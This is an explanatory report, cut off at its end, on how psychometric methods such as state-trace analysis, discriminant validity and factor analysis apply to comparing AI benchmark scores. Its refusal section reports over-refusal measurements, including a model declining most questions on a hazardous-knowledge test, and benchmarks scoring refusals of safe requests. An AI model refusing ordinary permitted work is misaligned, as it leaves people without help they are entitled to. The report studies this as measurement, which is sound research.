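Real scores contain error, so some points will be out of order by chance. *A statistical test of the equality of latent orders* (Kalish, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test that many researchers now use. The test first finds the set of scores closest to the real ones that puts the cases in the same order on both tasks. It then simulates many data sets in which that common order is true, and checks how often noise alone produces a misfit as large as the real one.

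In the example, the smallest adjustment is to give S and T the same translation score, 48.5. The length of the test determines whether the data rule this out. With 200 questions, S's 7-point lead has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be noise. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

A non-significant result does not show that one quantity is enough, because the test may have been too weak to detect a second. Bayesian versions, such as the one Prince, Brown and Heathcote published in 2012, can measure the evidence for a single curve as well as against it. Both kinds of test can mislead if they treat the errors in the two scores as independent when they are not. This could easily happen with two AI benchmarks if the same model grades the answers on both.

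### Reanalyses in psychology

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied the test to two bodies of evidence that psychologists had cited for distinct mental processes. The first concerned the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Time pressure made their judgements depend more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether the argument was valid. When Stephens and colleagues plotted the four types of argument, the points fell very close to a single rising curve, even though the effect of time pressure looks like a sign of two kinds of reasoning.

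Stephens and colleagues ran 16 such tests on data from nine papers. Most of the papers did not report how much individual scores varied, so the researchers tried several standard deviations. With 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1), which they considered optimistic, six tests found a significant violation, but none did with 0.20 or 0.30.

The second body of evidence concerned how people learn to sort pictures into categories. One theory holds that people use one system for categories with a simple verbal rule and another for categories without one. Stephens and colleagues found significant violations in 10 of 63 datasets, more than the three or so that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce (calculated for this report), although some datasets shared scores. Of the 13 datasets listed as showing different, often opposite, effects on the two tasks, only one had a significant violation. In that experiment,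 people earned a bonus only if both they and a partner reached a target score. This pressure improved learning of categories without a simple verbal rule and impaired learning of categories with one.

Some of the non-significant results may reflect weak tests, as Stephens and colleagues acknowledge. The time-pressure experiment had only four points to plot. But apparent violations can also disappear in follow-up experiments. Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010) found one when they reanalysed an earlier experiment on category learning, but when they ran three modified versions of that experiment, the results pointed to a single resource.

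F. Gregory Ashby, who helped develop the two-system theory of category learning, called the conclusion of Stephens and colleagues "preordained" in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* (Ashby, 2019). *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) proves that a rising curve rules out a double dissociation but not a single one. Almost all the effects in the category-learning studies were single dissociations, so a rising curve could not rule them out.

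That is correct, but those effects still do not show that there are two hidden quantities. In the previous section, damage to one shared resource produced a single dissociation, and the patients' scores all lie on one rising curve. Most of the category-learning data are likewise compatible with two systems but can be explained without them.

### What the second quantity might be

Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, recommended state-trace analysis for testing theories about the number of mental processes. Ashby and Bamber reply that it can show only how many quantities vary in the data, and that this number need not match the number of systems or processes. In their example of a cannon, the amount of gunpowder and the angle of the barrel both affect how high and how far the ball goes. One could describe the flight as a single process governed by Newton's laws or as two processes,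 vertical and horizontal motion, and plotting height against distance cannot settle which description to use.

In the cannon example, the pattern also depends on which quantity varies. If the gunner changes only the amount of powder, height and distance increase together and the points lie on one rising curve. If the gunner changes only the angle, from 30° to 45° to 60°, height increases each time but distance increases and then decreases, which is a reversed association even though only one quantity has changed.

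Bamber's original method could handle this case because it tested whether the points lay on any single curve, rising or not. But a few points always fit on some curve, so that test needs many closely spaced points. Most later studies test only for a rising curve, so one quantity with a peak can look like two.

Accuracy can peak at a moderate level of caution. Loftus noted that accuracy on a yes-or-no memory test does not simply rise or fall with how readily people say yes, since saying yes to almost everything or almost nothing lowers it. The same is true of a benchmark that asks models to flag faulty code. Two equally skilled models could therefore score differently because one raises more false alarms, and this could reverse their order relative to another test.

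Skill with the test format can also be the second quantity. If the translation test in the example is multiple choice and S's developer trained it on many multiple-choice questions, S could beat T without being better at translation.

An artificial network can also produce more than one curve in a state-trace plot without having a second system. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, applied the method to a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. They changed only its learning rate, which controls how much the network adjusts after each error, and this produced plots with more than one curve.

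### Choosing models and judging the size of a violation

Five models make ten pairs, but most are unlikely to change order from one test to the other. U is so far ahead of R on every test that even a large difference in specialised skill might not reverse their order. Small, medium and large versions of the same model could rank in that order on almost any pair of benchmarks, so a single rising curve would be weak evidence that the abilities are the same. Models with similar scores on one test are the most informative, because even a modest difference in a second ability could change their order on the other.

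A study with dozens of models and thousands of questions has the opposite problem. Two benchmarks will rarely put so many models in exactly the same order, and long tests make even small reversals statistically significant. Evaluators therefore need to know how large the violation is. In the coding and translation example, changing two translation scores by 3.5 points each would restore a single rising curve. Even if more questions confirmed the violation, an evaluator who needed translation scores only to within five points could still predict them for these five models from coding alone. Predictions for a sixth model could be much worse, because the curve was fitted to the first five.

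## Discriminant validity and the comparison of tests

When two tests rank models differently, the tests may measure different abilities or may differ only in format. Psychologists have the same problem when they test people, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to distinguish the two explanations. It describes every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of a trait and a particular method of measuring it. One test cannot show how much each contributes to the score, so the paper recommends measuring several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

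### Two abilities in two formats

Suppose a researcher tests a group of models on planning and memory, using two tests for each ability. One is multiple-choice, and the other asks for written answers, which another LLM grades. The four tests give six pairwise correlations. The table shows three invented sets of results.

| Pair of tests | Distinct abilities | One ability | Format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
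| Planning in both formats | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Memory in both formats | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Planning and memory, both multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Planning and memory, both written | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Planning multiple choice, memory written | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Planning written, memory multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Campbell and Fiske first ask whether different tests of the same ability agree, which is convergent validity. In the "distinct abilities" column they do, at 0.70 and 0.65. Discriminant validity then requires these correlations to be higher than those between tests of different abilities, even when the tests of different abilities share a format. That holds too, since the highest such correlation is 0.45. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the abilities to show the same pattern of relations in every combination of formats, but checking this takes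 at least three abilities.)

In the "one ability" column, planning tests agree with memory tests about as well as they agree with each other, so there is no evidence of two abilities. In the last column, two multiple-choice tests agree far better than two planning tests do. This is a method effect, which is agreement that comes from a shared format or scorer rather than a shared ability.

In that last situation, the two planning tests correlate at only 0.35, so it is unclear whether either measures planning. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice planning test and the written memory test would not see this, and might conclude from their correlation of 0.30 that planning and memory are distinct abilities.

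*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automated ways of scoring psychological traits. Their scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average, and their scores for different traits were about as weakly related. Two methods that produced random numbers would also show weak correlations between different traits, so the second result does not by itself support the paper's interpretation that neither method confuses one trait with another.

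Changing the format of a test's questions can completely change how AI models rank. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models describe their own tendencies, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Some questions asked the models to rate a statement about themselves, and others asked them to choose one of four responses to a scenario. Both formats covered the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

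Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failed discriminant validity was a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with three parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The social test therefore gave no reason to believe in a separate social intelligence, though a better test might have done.

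### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers every correlation in such a matrix. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(r_a × r_b)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and r_a and r_b are their reliabilities. The formula works because unrelated errors spread out each set of scores without making the two sets move together. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by √(r_a × r_b). If two abilities are perfectly related and each test has a reliability of 0.6, the scores correlate at only 0.6, and dividing by √(0.6 × 0.6) recovers the true value of 1.

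The corrected correlation depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. Running the same questions twice captures only the randomness in a model's answers. To measure the effect of the choice of questions, researchers have to compare different sets of questions. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.57, and each has a reliability of 0.95 when the same questions are repeated but 0.60 when the questions change. The corrected correlation is 0.60 with the first reliability and 0.95 with the second. A claim about abilities should hold for other questions of the same kind, so the second reliability is usually the right one to use.

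Correcting for unreliability also magnifies uncertainty. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at 0.40 with ratings by people who read their answers. The ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Scaling that interval by the same factor gives about −0.3 to beyond 1 (calculated for this report), which excludes only the more strongly negative correlations.

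The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same LLM grades both tests, shared errors tend to make the corrected correlation too high. Contreras found that models' descriptions of how responsive they were correlated at 0.53 with ratings by LLM judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. This may reflect something the LLMs share, though chance could explain the difference in a cohort of 25.

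### How low a correlation should be

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, say that two measures have discriminant validity when the absolute value of their correlation, after correction for noise, is low enough for researchers to regard them as measuring distinct things. Researchers have proposed several criteria for "low enough".

Claes Fornell and David Larcker published a popular criterion for discriminant validity in 1981. It requires the average reliability of the individual questions in each test to exceed the square of the correlation between the tests, corrected for noise. Rönkkö and Cho point out that this compares a quantity that depends on noise with one that does not. More reliable questions can therefore make two nearly identical abilities look distinct. If the questions have an average reliability of 0.52, a corrected correlation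 of 0.75 fails, because its square is 0.56. If their average reliability is 0.85, a corrected correlation of 0.91 passes, because its square is 0.83.

The criterion is still used. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies it to questionnaire answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and people, and all five sets of answers meet it. The paper calculates the correlations separately for each model, so they describe variation among one model's answers and cannot show whether the traits vary separately across models.

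The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which Henseler and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the average correlation between questions from different tests by the geometric mean of the average correlations between questions within each test. If questions within each test correlate at 0.30 on average and questions from different tests at 0.24, the ratio is 0.24 / √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.80. Researchers often want it to be below 0.85 or 0.90.

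Rönkkö and Cho proved that this ratio is Spearman's correction with a particular estimate of reliability, which assumes that all the questions are equally good. When they simulated tests with questions of very unequal quality, the ratio averaged 0.99 for a true correlation of 0.90. A revised version, *HTMT2*, reduces this bias but works only if all the correlations between questions are positive.

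Rönkkö and Cho instead recommend fitting a factor model, which estimates the correlation between the hidden abilities directly, and checking the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval. They see no evidence of a problem if that limit is below 0.8. They call the problem marginal from 0.8 to 0.9, moderate from 0.9 to 1, and severe at 1 or above. The cut-offs come from their reading of published studies, in which researchers seldom worried about correlations below 0.8 and nearly always worried about those above 0.9.

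An estimated correlation below 1 is weak evidence that two abilities are distinct. If they were perfectly related, random error would still put the estimate below 1 about half the time. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below 1 solves that problem, but with enough data a correlation of 0.98 would pass, even though each ability would account for 96% of the variation in the other. A cut-off of 0.8 is much harder to meet with AI models. Even with noiseless scores and a correlation of 0.70, it would take about 75 independent models to put the whole interval below 0.8 (calculated for this report with Fisher's transformation).

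None of these criteria shows why a correlation is high or low. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45 because one is always stuck at zero. An easy coding benchmark and a very hard one could likewise correlate weakly while measuring the same ability, since the easy one cannot separate strong models and the hard one cannot separate weak ones. The criteria also cannot detect a method effect when all the data come from one format, which requires a comparison across formats, as Campbell and Fiske proposed.

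### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to 53 models from 31 families. It labelled each of 56 benchmarks with the concept the benchmark was meant to measure. Seventeen were about capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were about safety, such as bias and refusal.

The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models followed the required answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

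For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models. They then compared the average correlation for pairs with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels. To get confidence intervals, they resampled whole families of models, because related models tend to score alike.

Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no better than those with different labels, except for summarisation. The difference in average agreement was zero to two decimal places, and it stayed within 0.01 of zero when they analysed older and newer models separately.

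Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less well, by 0.29 on average. Noise could explain part of that gap, since the correlations are uncorrected and some safety benchmarks may be less reliable. Labels such as "bias" may also cover several things, as Desai and colleagues suggest.

In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used answers to individual questions from 37 benchmarks. They modelled the probability that a model answers a question correctly as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's hidden trait and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version that gave each model a single θ and another that gave it a separate θ for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better.

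The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate traits raised AUC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark was about reasoning and the other about knowledge, 0.016 when both were about reasoning, and 0.002 when both were about knowledge. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differed from one another slightly more than they differed from knowledge benchmarks.

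So these benchmarks do not separate reasoning from knowledge, but this is far from showing that the two are one ability. The reasoning label covers school maths, law-school logic puzzles and filling gaps in tables of data. If those tasks call on different abilities, the label does not name a single ability that could be compared with knowledge.

The models in the cohort also range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and bigger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in such scores appears to be a stand-in for model size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove a general factor.

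A strong correlation would not surprise psychologists either. Freiesleben suggests starting from a leading theory of human abilities. The theory distinguishes reasoning from long-term retrieval but predicts that the two correlate, because both depend on general ability.

### Format effects and a mislabelled benchmark

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared format predicts agreement better than a shared concept. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that had to match a set answer, and free responses graded by an LLM. In a regression on both kinds of similarity, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two formats, LLM-graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

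These figures are weaker evidence of a method effect than they look, because format and concept overlap almost completely in this sample. LLM judges scored every refusal benchmark except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception, a multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark called SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, which supports a method effect. But it is only one benchmark, and choosing between two options may not draw on the same tendency as declining a request.

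Their comparison of bias benchmarks is more convincing because it separates the effect of a benchmark's design from the effect of its content. Several of these benchmarks score gender and race separately. If the scores measured two kinds of bias, a gender score should agree best with gender scores from other benchmarks. Instead, scores for different groups from the same benchmark agreed much better than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.72.

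Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

To test the label, Desai and colleagues took BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score. An earlier factor analysis had suggested this, so they had a hypothesis before they looked at their own data. They found a similar difference, 0.14, for a benchmark in which models predict people's incomes, a task that seems to depend on knowledge. That hypothesis came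 from the same correlations they used to test it, so the evidence for it is weaker.

Bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that a bias benchmark could easily agree more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ might still measure bias in models that reason well, but a high BBQ score is poor evidence that a model would do well on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

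### Refusal and over-refusal

Campbell and Fiske observed that whether something counts as a trait or a method effect depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and a model's caution can be either. When Desai and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hazardous knowledge, it declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted the refusals as wrong answers. The score therefore reflects the model's caution as well as its knowledge.

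Other benchmarks measure caution deliberately. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines dangerous requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers safe ones, so a high score is good on both. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds of score, with −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones. Using separate hidden traits for the two concepts also improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. The improvement was 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. They present refusal and over-refusal as concepts that the benchmarks do distinguish.

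But a single threshold of caution could produce both results, as with the two models in the previous section that differed only in caution. In this invented example with three such models, the log-odds of refusing are c + 1 for a dangerous request and c − 1 for a safe one, where c is the model's caution.

| Model | Caution, c | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests answered | Average score |
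|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| Moderate | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Strict | 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |

The shared-trait model cannot represent this pattern. It assumes that a higher θ makes a correct answer more likely on every question, but more caution makes a correct answer more likely on dangerous requests and less likely on safe ones. Its best fit rates the three AI models as about equally good at everything. A model with separate traits can rank them in opposite orders on refusal and over-refusal, so it predicts much better.

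Reversing one set of scores solves the problem. If the researcher counts refusals of safe requests instead of answers, the figures become 12%, 27% and 50%, which rise along with refusals of dangerous requests, and one θ fits both sets of scores.

Desai and colleagues note in a footnote that the shared-trait model cannot represent an inverse relation, so they reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capability scores. They mention no reversal for over-refusal, which they list as accuracy on safe prompts. If they did not reverse those scores too, the figure of 0.062 is not evidence for two traits, because a single threshold of caution would also have produced a large improvement.

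The correlation is a better clue, because it would be −1 if there were a single threshold and the tests had no noise. One possible reason it is only −0.42 is that the scores also depend on discernment, meaning how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones. More discernment raises both scores, while more caution raises the refusal score and lowers the over-refusal score. If the refusal score is discernment plus caution, the over-refusal score is discernment minus caution, and discernment and caution are uncorrelated, then the correlation between the scores is (V_d − V_c) / (V_d + V_c), where V_d and V_c are the variances of discernment and caution. A correlation of −0.42 would then mean that the variance of caution across the cohort is about 2.4 times that of discernment (calculated for this report, ignoring noise).

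The other possible reason is that the benchmarks are noisy or cover different kinds of request. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often agreed poorly with one another. If the benchmarks of each kind had an average correlation of 0.42 among themselves, dividing −0.42 by that average, as in the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, would give −1, and a single threshold would be enough to explain the correlation.

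The next step is to repeat the comparison with the over-refusal scores reversed, since Desai and colleagues have released their data. If assuming separate traits still improved prediction much more than it does for two refusal benchmarks, a single threshold would not be an adequate explanation.

Researchers could also estimate discernment directly, using the three benchmarks that contain both dangerous and safe requests (OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest). For each model, they would subtract the log-odds of refusing a safe request from the log-odds of refusing a dangerous one. In the table, this difference is 2 for all three models because they differ only in caution. If the difference varied among real models by more than noise would explain, and ranked them similarly on all three benchmarks, that would be good evidence that discernment is a trait separate from caution. Without such evidence,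 a model's high refusal score may be due to caution alone.

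## What is left once general capability is removed

If some models in the cohort are better at everything, scores on two abilities will correlate even when the abilities have nothing else in common. Researchers therefore often try to remove general capability from the scores and study what remains, but the results depend heavily on how they remove it.

### Why scores rise together

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. The average was higher partly because the models' scores contained little noise, with a median reliability of 0.97. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on a leaderboard from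 July 2026.

Developers tend to improve everything at once. Newer models are often larger, they learn from overlapping internet text, and developers know which benchmarks people will look at. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a linear trend in release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks.

The general factor summarises these correlations, but it need not be a single thing inside the models. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each mental test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. A general factor among AI models could likewise come from dozens of separate improvements that developers happened to make together.

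### Shared and specific variation

Factor analysis splits scores into a part that several tests share and a part specific to each test:

x = Lf + e

For one model, x is the list of its test scores, each in standard deviations from the cohort's average, and f is the list of its levels on the hidden factors. L is a table of loadings, the weights of each factor in each test, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain.

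Suppose there is one factor, with a loading of 0.9 on coding and 0.8 on maths. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should be 0.9 standard deviations above average on coding. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in coding scores, and the two tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85, this factor alone does not explain the correlation. A second factor that affects both tests, perhaps skill at working through many steps, could account for the remaining 0.13.

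The remainder e contains both noise and any ability that only one of the tests measures, so factor analysis cannot identify an ability from a single benchmark.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of tests that capture the most variation. Kearns explains that this amounts to setting e to zero, which mixes noise and the quirks of individual tests into the supposed abilities.

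### Why researchers find different numbers of factors

To decide how many factors to keep, researchers usually find the combination of tests with the most variance, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The variance of each combination is its eigenvalue. Each test contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues for 12 tests add up to 12.

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data with the same numbers of models and tests would usually produce. Some researchers add factors until the factors together account for a chosen share of the variance.

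Parallel analysis is stricter in small cohorts. In Zhu's simulations with 12 tests and 96 models, the largest eigenvalue from random data had a 95th percentile of 1.79. With 4,395 models, that percentile would be about 1.1 (calculated for this report), so a weak factor could pass in the larger cohort and fail in the smaller one. A rule based on a share of the variance doesn't adjust for cohort size and may keep factors that are mostly noise.

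The early studies covered models that are now obsolete, but they show how much analytic choices matter. Kearns describes a 2023 study in which Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from data on 29 models and called them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor by the usual standards. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

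Newer studies still disagree about the number of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report one general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of the variance. They found that six or seven factors merged some of the skills and that nine or ten added redundant ones, but they do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Some of the eight are only weakly related to the tasks. For example, the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any one task (calculated for this report).

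A one-factor model and an eight-factor model can also describe similar data. The loadings are not unique, because a researcher can rotate the factors, which redivides the shared variance among them without changing the fit. Maimon and colleagues treated their factors as uncorrelated. Zhu explains that this spreads general capability across all of them, so no single factor looks dominant.

### Removing the effect of model size

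Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. For each task, he fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its size in parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remained. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the subtraction and six after it.

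Kearns also found that the largest factor's share of the common variance, which is the variance that all the factors together explain, fell from 72% in an ordinary factor analysis to 41% in his preferred model. That model included size and also converted the scores to a scale similar to log-odds. The drop came from the change of scale rather than from including size, because a version with the new scale but without size also gave 41%.

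Model size explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so models of the same size still differed considerably on it. This weakens Kearns's conclusion that the factor is a stand-in for size.

### Removing the effect of release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The leaderboard data covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. Zhu classed four of the 12 benchmarks as "economic" because they imitate paid work or tasks that require several steps with tools. These were GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking requests) and τ²-Bench (other tool use). The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

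Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance. The first of three factors, the general factor, carried 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu removed a linear date trend from every benchmark, the general factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 Zhu had specified, but its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so these data cannot show whether the adjustment weakens the general factor.

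The 74.5% figure is also uncertain because it depends on how the first factor is aligned. The strongest combination of benchmarks had an eigenvalue of 9.53, and the three factors together explained 10.45 units of variance, so a first factor aligned with that combination would carry about 90% of the common variance (calculated for this report). Zhu's method aligned the factor differently, and Zhu notes that the data determine its direction only weakly, which may partly explain the wide interval. When Zhu used ranks, log-odds or one row per model, the share was between 90% and 95%.

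The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis supported only one factor for the full set of benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. But that factor was not specifically economic, because a test of broad knowledge loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks, and a set of hard coding tasks loaded on it at 0.82.

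### When structure and prediction disagree

Zhu also tested whether three factors predict a model's score on each economic benchmark better than its average score does. Both the factors and the average came from the other 11 benchmarks. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors without the models whose scores they would predict.

With ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of its weights, adding the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This is a modest gain, since the scores had a variance of 1. The average alone explained 77% of the variance in economic scores, and adding the factors raised that to 81%.

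With two methods based on decision trees, adding the factors instead increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. A decision tree approximates a slope with a series of steps, and it needs many examples to do this for three factors at once. The trees had fewer than 96 examples, and they were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average alone. This shows that the gain depends on the method, but it does not refute the linear result.

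The structural and predictive tests disagree mainly because a second factor is much harder to establish than a small gain in prediction. In the unadjusted scores, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, leaving 2.47 for all the others. To pass parallel analysis, the second had to be at least 1.57, or 64% of that remainder (calculated for this report), but it was 0.91. A second ability would have had to account for most of the remaining variation across all 12 benchmarks, whereas prediction can improve if a few benchmarks share a much smaller amount of variation.

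Neither test shows that economic benchmarks measure anything unique. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra structure is not limited to the economic ones. Zhu also never withheld all four economic benchmarks at once, so the predictors for each one included the other three.

A more basic problem with reading the gain as evidence of uniqueness is that a benchmark that measured something unique would be hard to predict from the others by any method. Better prediction means that the other benchmarks already contain more of the same information. Any unique ability must be in the 19% of the variance that the factors did not explain, along with the noise. One way to look for it would be to test whether adding GDPval to all the other benchmarks improves predictions of how well models do real paid work.

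### How subtracting an average creates trade-offs

Removing general capability by subtracting each model's average score from its score on each test makes unrelated abilities look opposed.

Suppose general capability raises all k scores equally, and the specific parts e₁ to e_k are unrelated and have the same variance v. The subtraction then leaves eᵢ − ē on test i, where ē is the average of the specific parts.

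- Each remainder has a variance of v(1 − 1/k).
- Any two remainders have a covariance of −v/k.
- Their correlation is therefore −1/(k − 1).

A model's remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remainders on k tests have equal variances, their average correlation is exactly −1/(k − 1), even when the abilities are related. That is −1 with two tests, −0.25 with five and about −0.09 with 12. The average correlation therefore contains no information about whether the abilities are related.

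Krakauer removed the first principal component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. All five had nearly equal weights in that component, so this was almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. With five benchmarks, that subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25 between the remainders, so the −0.24 that Krakauer found does not support Krakauer's conclusion that models gain some capabilities at the expense of others. Krakauer also notes that in a smaller set of four benchmarks, four of the six correlations were negative in two separate periods, but with four benchmarks the subtraction pushes the average towards −0.33 in every period.

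The individual pairs are more informative, since they ranged from −0.80 to +0.59. Competition maths correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. That may reflect two real clusters, although 19 models are too few to be confident. The pattern is not evidence of a trade-off, because when Krakauer removed the release-date trend instead, all ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71. The correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, which had been −0.80, was +0.47.

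### Removing part of the ability itself

An average of the same tests also contains some of the ability the researcher wants to isolate. In an invented example, a model has the same general level on four tests but is especially good at coding.

| | Coding test 1 | Coding test 2 | Maths | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General level | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Specific skill | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
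| Score | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Score minus the model's average of 65 | +5 | +5 | −5 | −5 |

The subtraction halves the model's advantage in coding and makes it look weak in maths and translation when it isn't. A general factor estimated from these four tests would cause the same problem, because two of them measure coding. The researcher removes more of an ability when more of the tests depend on it.

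The obvious way to remove general capability is to estimate it from other tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six domains in 83 models. After controlling for fluid reasoning, measured separately, a single factor still accounted for 76.8%. The paper concludes that creativity is more than fluid reasoning.

That conclusion is plausible, but an outside measure can remove too little. Suppose A and B both depend on general capability with a loading of 0.9 and share nothing else, so they correlate at 0.81. If the measure of general capability has a reliability of 0.8, it correlates with each of them at 0.9 × √0.8 = 0.805. The correlation that remains after removing it is

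(0.81 − 0.805²) / (1 − 0.805²) ≈ 0.46

A researcher could easily mistake this remainder for a second shared ability, but a perfectly reliable measure would have left none. Fluid reasoning is also only one part of general capability, so the creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* may still contain much of the rest.

The 76.8% is also a share of the variance that was left, after rescaling. It shows that one factor still accounted for most of the remaining variance, but not how much variance remained. The same applies to Zhu's 59.6%. In 58 configurations with known training compute, removing date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Removing both cannot have left more of the original variation in the scores than removing date alone, so the drop in the share does not measure how much general capability was removed.

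### Choosing what to remove

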